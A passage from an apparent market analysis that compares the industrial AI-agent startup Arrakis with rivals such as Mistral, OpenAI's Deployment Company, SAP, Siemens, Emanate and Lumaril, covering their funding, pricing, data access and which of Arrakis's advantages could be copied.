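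So far, this looks more like competition for Prometheus. But Mistral also works with Airbus, the company in Quintanilla's example. According to Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026), Mistral is putting AI "at the core of the company's operations and processes", as well as into design and aircraft systems. That phrase, from a promotional summary, is vague, but it covers much of the "everything around it" that Arrakis wants to handle. Mistral also sells a general agent called Vibe that works through a user's inbox and runs recurring processes.

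BMW and ASML are also Mistral customers, and BMW works with Mistral on crash simulation. ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025, so its decision to use Mistral is weaker evidence of quality than BMW's. All three companies are very large, and Mistral's engineers may never contact a family-controlled shipping firm.

Arrakis depends on Mistral only to a limited extent, because customers can keep the models they have downloaded. Mistral can still change the terms for later models or raise the price of hosting. Arrakis also brings Mistral users it might not reach by itself.

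### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic supply the models for most of Arrakis's first agents, but OpenAI also competes with Arrakis through the OpenAI Deployment Company. That company has $4 billion in initial funding, more than 100 times Arrakis's total, and its engineers can presumably talk directly to the people who build the models.

OpenAI earns money when a customer's agents use its models, so its engineers have little reason to recommend a cheaper one from Mistral or Z.ai, even when it would be good enough. Arrakis can recommend models from any of these companies. This difference matters most to customers with large token bills.

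OpenAI's Olivier Godement has nevertheless invested in Arrakis as an individual. OpenAI itself is not known to hold any shares. Nobody has reported how much he invested or why.

The commercial interests of OpenAI and Arrakis partly coincide. Some industrial companies might not use AI agents without help from a supplier like Arrakis, and OpenAI earns revenue while their first agents run on its models. It loses some of that revenue when Arrakis switches the agents to another model, but the amounts are small at Arrakis's present size. The late-delivery agent in the earlier example cost $630 a month to run on GPT-6.2 Sol. If Arrakis moved 100 such agents to other models, OpenAI would lose about $756,000 a year.

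These investors' interests conflict when Arrakis and the OpenAI Deployment Company want the same customer. Individual investors with small stakes seldom sit on the board, but some receive regular updates on sales and customers. A customer that is also negotiating with OpenAI could reasonably ask Arrakis what its investors learn about the customer's projects. Arrakis's ties to Anthropic, through their shared investor Accel, are less direct.

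### Companies that already hold the data

Makers of business and factory software don't need to send engineers to connect an agent to their own systems. In 2024 SAP, whose ERP software many manufacturers use, announced agents to resolve disputed invoices and handle accounting tasks such as processing invoices and updating ledgers. In 2025 Siemens, which makes factory equipment and the software that controls it, announced agents that carry out whole industrial tasks, directed by a coordinating program.

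Motive is an American company that sells cameras, tracking devices and software for vehicle fleets. In *Motive brings agentic AI to physical operations* (Furrier, 2026), its chief product officer says that the data needed to prevent collisions and breakdowns "already lives in Motive". The agents Motive launched in October can call a driver, alert a manager or create a maintenance order when the data shows a problem. A trucking company that already uses Motive can start using the agents without a long project. Motive has not provided independently validated results, so it is unclear how often the agents raise false alarms or miss faults.

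These products are weakest when a task crosses several systems. In the pump manufacturer example, an agent from the ERP supplier would find the order and the recorded stock, but it might not see the planner's spreadsheet or the old email with another supplier's quotation. Arrakis's agents are supposed to work across all of these. Most industrial companies have software from many suppliers, so this is probably Arrakis's best argument against SAP and Siemens.

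An outside supplier like Arrakis needs access to a customer's ERP software, and the software's maker sets the terms. Celonis, a German company that uses data from business systems to find delays, sued the ERP maker SAP in 2025, alleging that SAP was making it hard and expensive for customers to share their data with other suppliers. SAP rejected the accusation. If ERP makers restrict access or charge more for it, Arrakis may have to use slower methods, such as operating the software through its screens. A large customer can object to such terms when it renews its contract, but a small one has less influence.

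### Startups with a narrower product

Some startups do one job for one kind of company. Emanate sells AI agents to distributors of industrial materials, which often lose orders because they reply slowly to phone calls and emails. Kiara Nirghin founded the company in 2025. In February 2026 it had fewer than ten staff and backing from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Peter Thiel, according to *Peter Thiel-backed industrial AI startup emerges from stealth* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

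Emanate and Arrakis work on opposite sides of the same transaction. Arrakis's agents help a manufacturer buy seals, while Emanate's could help the supplier quote a price for them. Both run their software on top of customers' existing systems and keep those customers' names confidential.

Emanate says it can raise a customer's revenue by 60–80%. It tests its software on one group of the customer's accounts and compares them with the rest over the same period. This is better than comparing a company before and after it adopts the software, because changes in prices and demand affect both groups. But the comparison is reliable only if the groups are alike, and salespeople may choose the accounts most likely to grow for the test.

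The 70% rise could also be from a small base. Suppose a distributor with $50 million in sales uses the software on 200 dormant accounts that spend $10,000 a year each. A 70% rise in their spending would add $1.4 million, or 2.8% of the distributor's sales. Some of that gain would come from the distributor's competitors, so it might shrink once they buy similar software.

In October, Emanate announced an investment from the venture arm of Koch, an American industrial group with annual revenue of more than $125 billion. The amount is not public. *Koch’s venture arm backs a16z-backed Emanate’s push* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Emanate is also working with companies Koch owns, though it would not name any that use the product. An investor with its own factories can give a startup customers as well as money, which none of Arrakis's venture firms can do to the same extent. When asked about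 the software's worst mistake, Nirghin said it had never made one. A buyer should ask how Emanate checks for mistakes, since errors in quoted prices can be hard to spot.

Other startups work much closer to machinery. Lumaril, another American startup, has reportedly raised $66 million at a valuation of $400 million, nearly three times Arrakis's. It connects to plant control systems and reportedly charges for the extra output, which is easier to measure than the results of office work. Its investor Lux Capital says the software uses data from production facilities to make decisions in nearly real time. Lux also mentions "codifying operator expertise", almost the same words Quintanilla used about the shipping company's spreadsheet.

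Two smaller companies also sell AI for plants. Gigaton spent five years developing its control software with plant operators, and Tech.eu's *Gigaton lands $26M to scale autonomous industrial control* (2026) reports that the software continuously adjusts how a plant runs. Applied Computing raised $20 million for a refinery model called Orbital. The Next Web's *Applied Computing raises $20m to build a foundation model for the refinery* explains that Orbital combines a language model with a model of the plant's physics and another that analyses sensor readings over time. Operators can use it to see how a change in one part of the refinery would affect the rest.

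None of these three competes much with Arrakis while it works at headquarters. If it moves into field operations, it will compete with suppliers that have worked on plants from the beginning. A general-purpose language model in a good harness is unlikely to match Orbital at predicting the temperature of a refinery column.

### Which differences could a rival copy?

The table compares the main competitors. Many of their contracts are private, so the prices are incomplete.

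| Rival | Main task | Access to data | Pricing | Size or funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Operations across a whole company | Links the customer's systems in its Ontology | Paid pilots, then annual contracts | About $8.5 billion in revenue expected for 2026 |
| Accenture | Advice and installation | The customer grants it for each project | Varies by contract | About $70 billion in annual revenue |
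| Prometheus | Designing products | No large public source; may buy manufacturers | Not announced | About $14.5 billion raised |
| Mistral | Models, simulation and industrial AI projects | The customer keeps control of its data | By the token, or by private contract | €1.3 billion from ASML alone in 2025 |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | Installing agents | The customer gives its engineers access | By private contract | $4 billion at launch |
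| SAP and Siemens | Agents in their own software | Their systems already hold much of it | Varies by product | SAP: more than €34 billion in annual revenue |
| Emanate | Industrial sales | Connects to existing sales systems | Not public | Amount not public |
| Lumaril | Running production plants | Live data from the plant | Reportedly by added output | Reportedly $66 million raised |

Most of these companies could easily match Arrakis's willingness to use any model, and Palantir already has. Even Mistral hosts a competitor's model. OpenAI is the exception, because it loses revenue when a customer switches to another company's model.

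Larger competitors could also match the performance fee. Accenture can absorb the loss from a failed project more easily than Arrakis, and can spread the risk over thousands of contracts. Larger competitors could offer small first projects with short deadlines too, but these may not be worth the trouble. If ten Palantir engineers can work on either a $1 million contract or one that grows to $15 million, Palantir will normally choose the second. Arrakis is safest with customers that are too small for Palantir and whose needs are too complicated for a standard SAP product.

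A rival would need longer to reproduce what Arrakis learns on site, such as which supplier takes four weeks when it promises two. But Arrakis has gathered this knowledge at only five companies, and Palantir has far more experience from its own customers. The knowledge also belongs at least partly to the customer, since Arrakis promises that customers keep their data and intellectual property. If a departing customer can take its recorded corrections with it, a competitor could use them to catch up quickly. Keeping that promise therefore makes Arrakis more dependent on good work and the owners' trust to retain customers.
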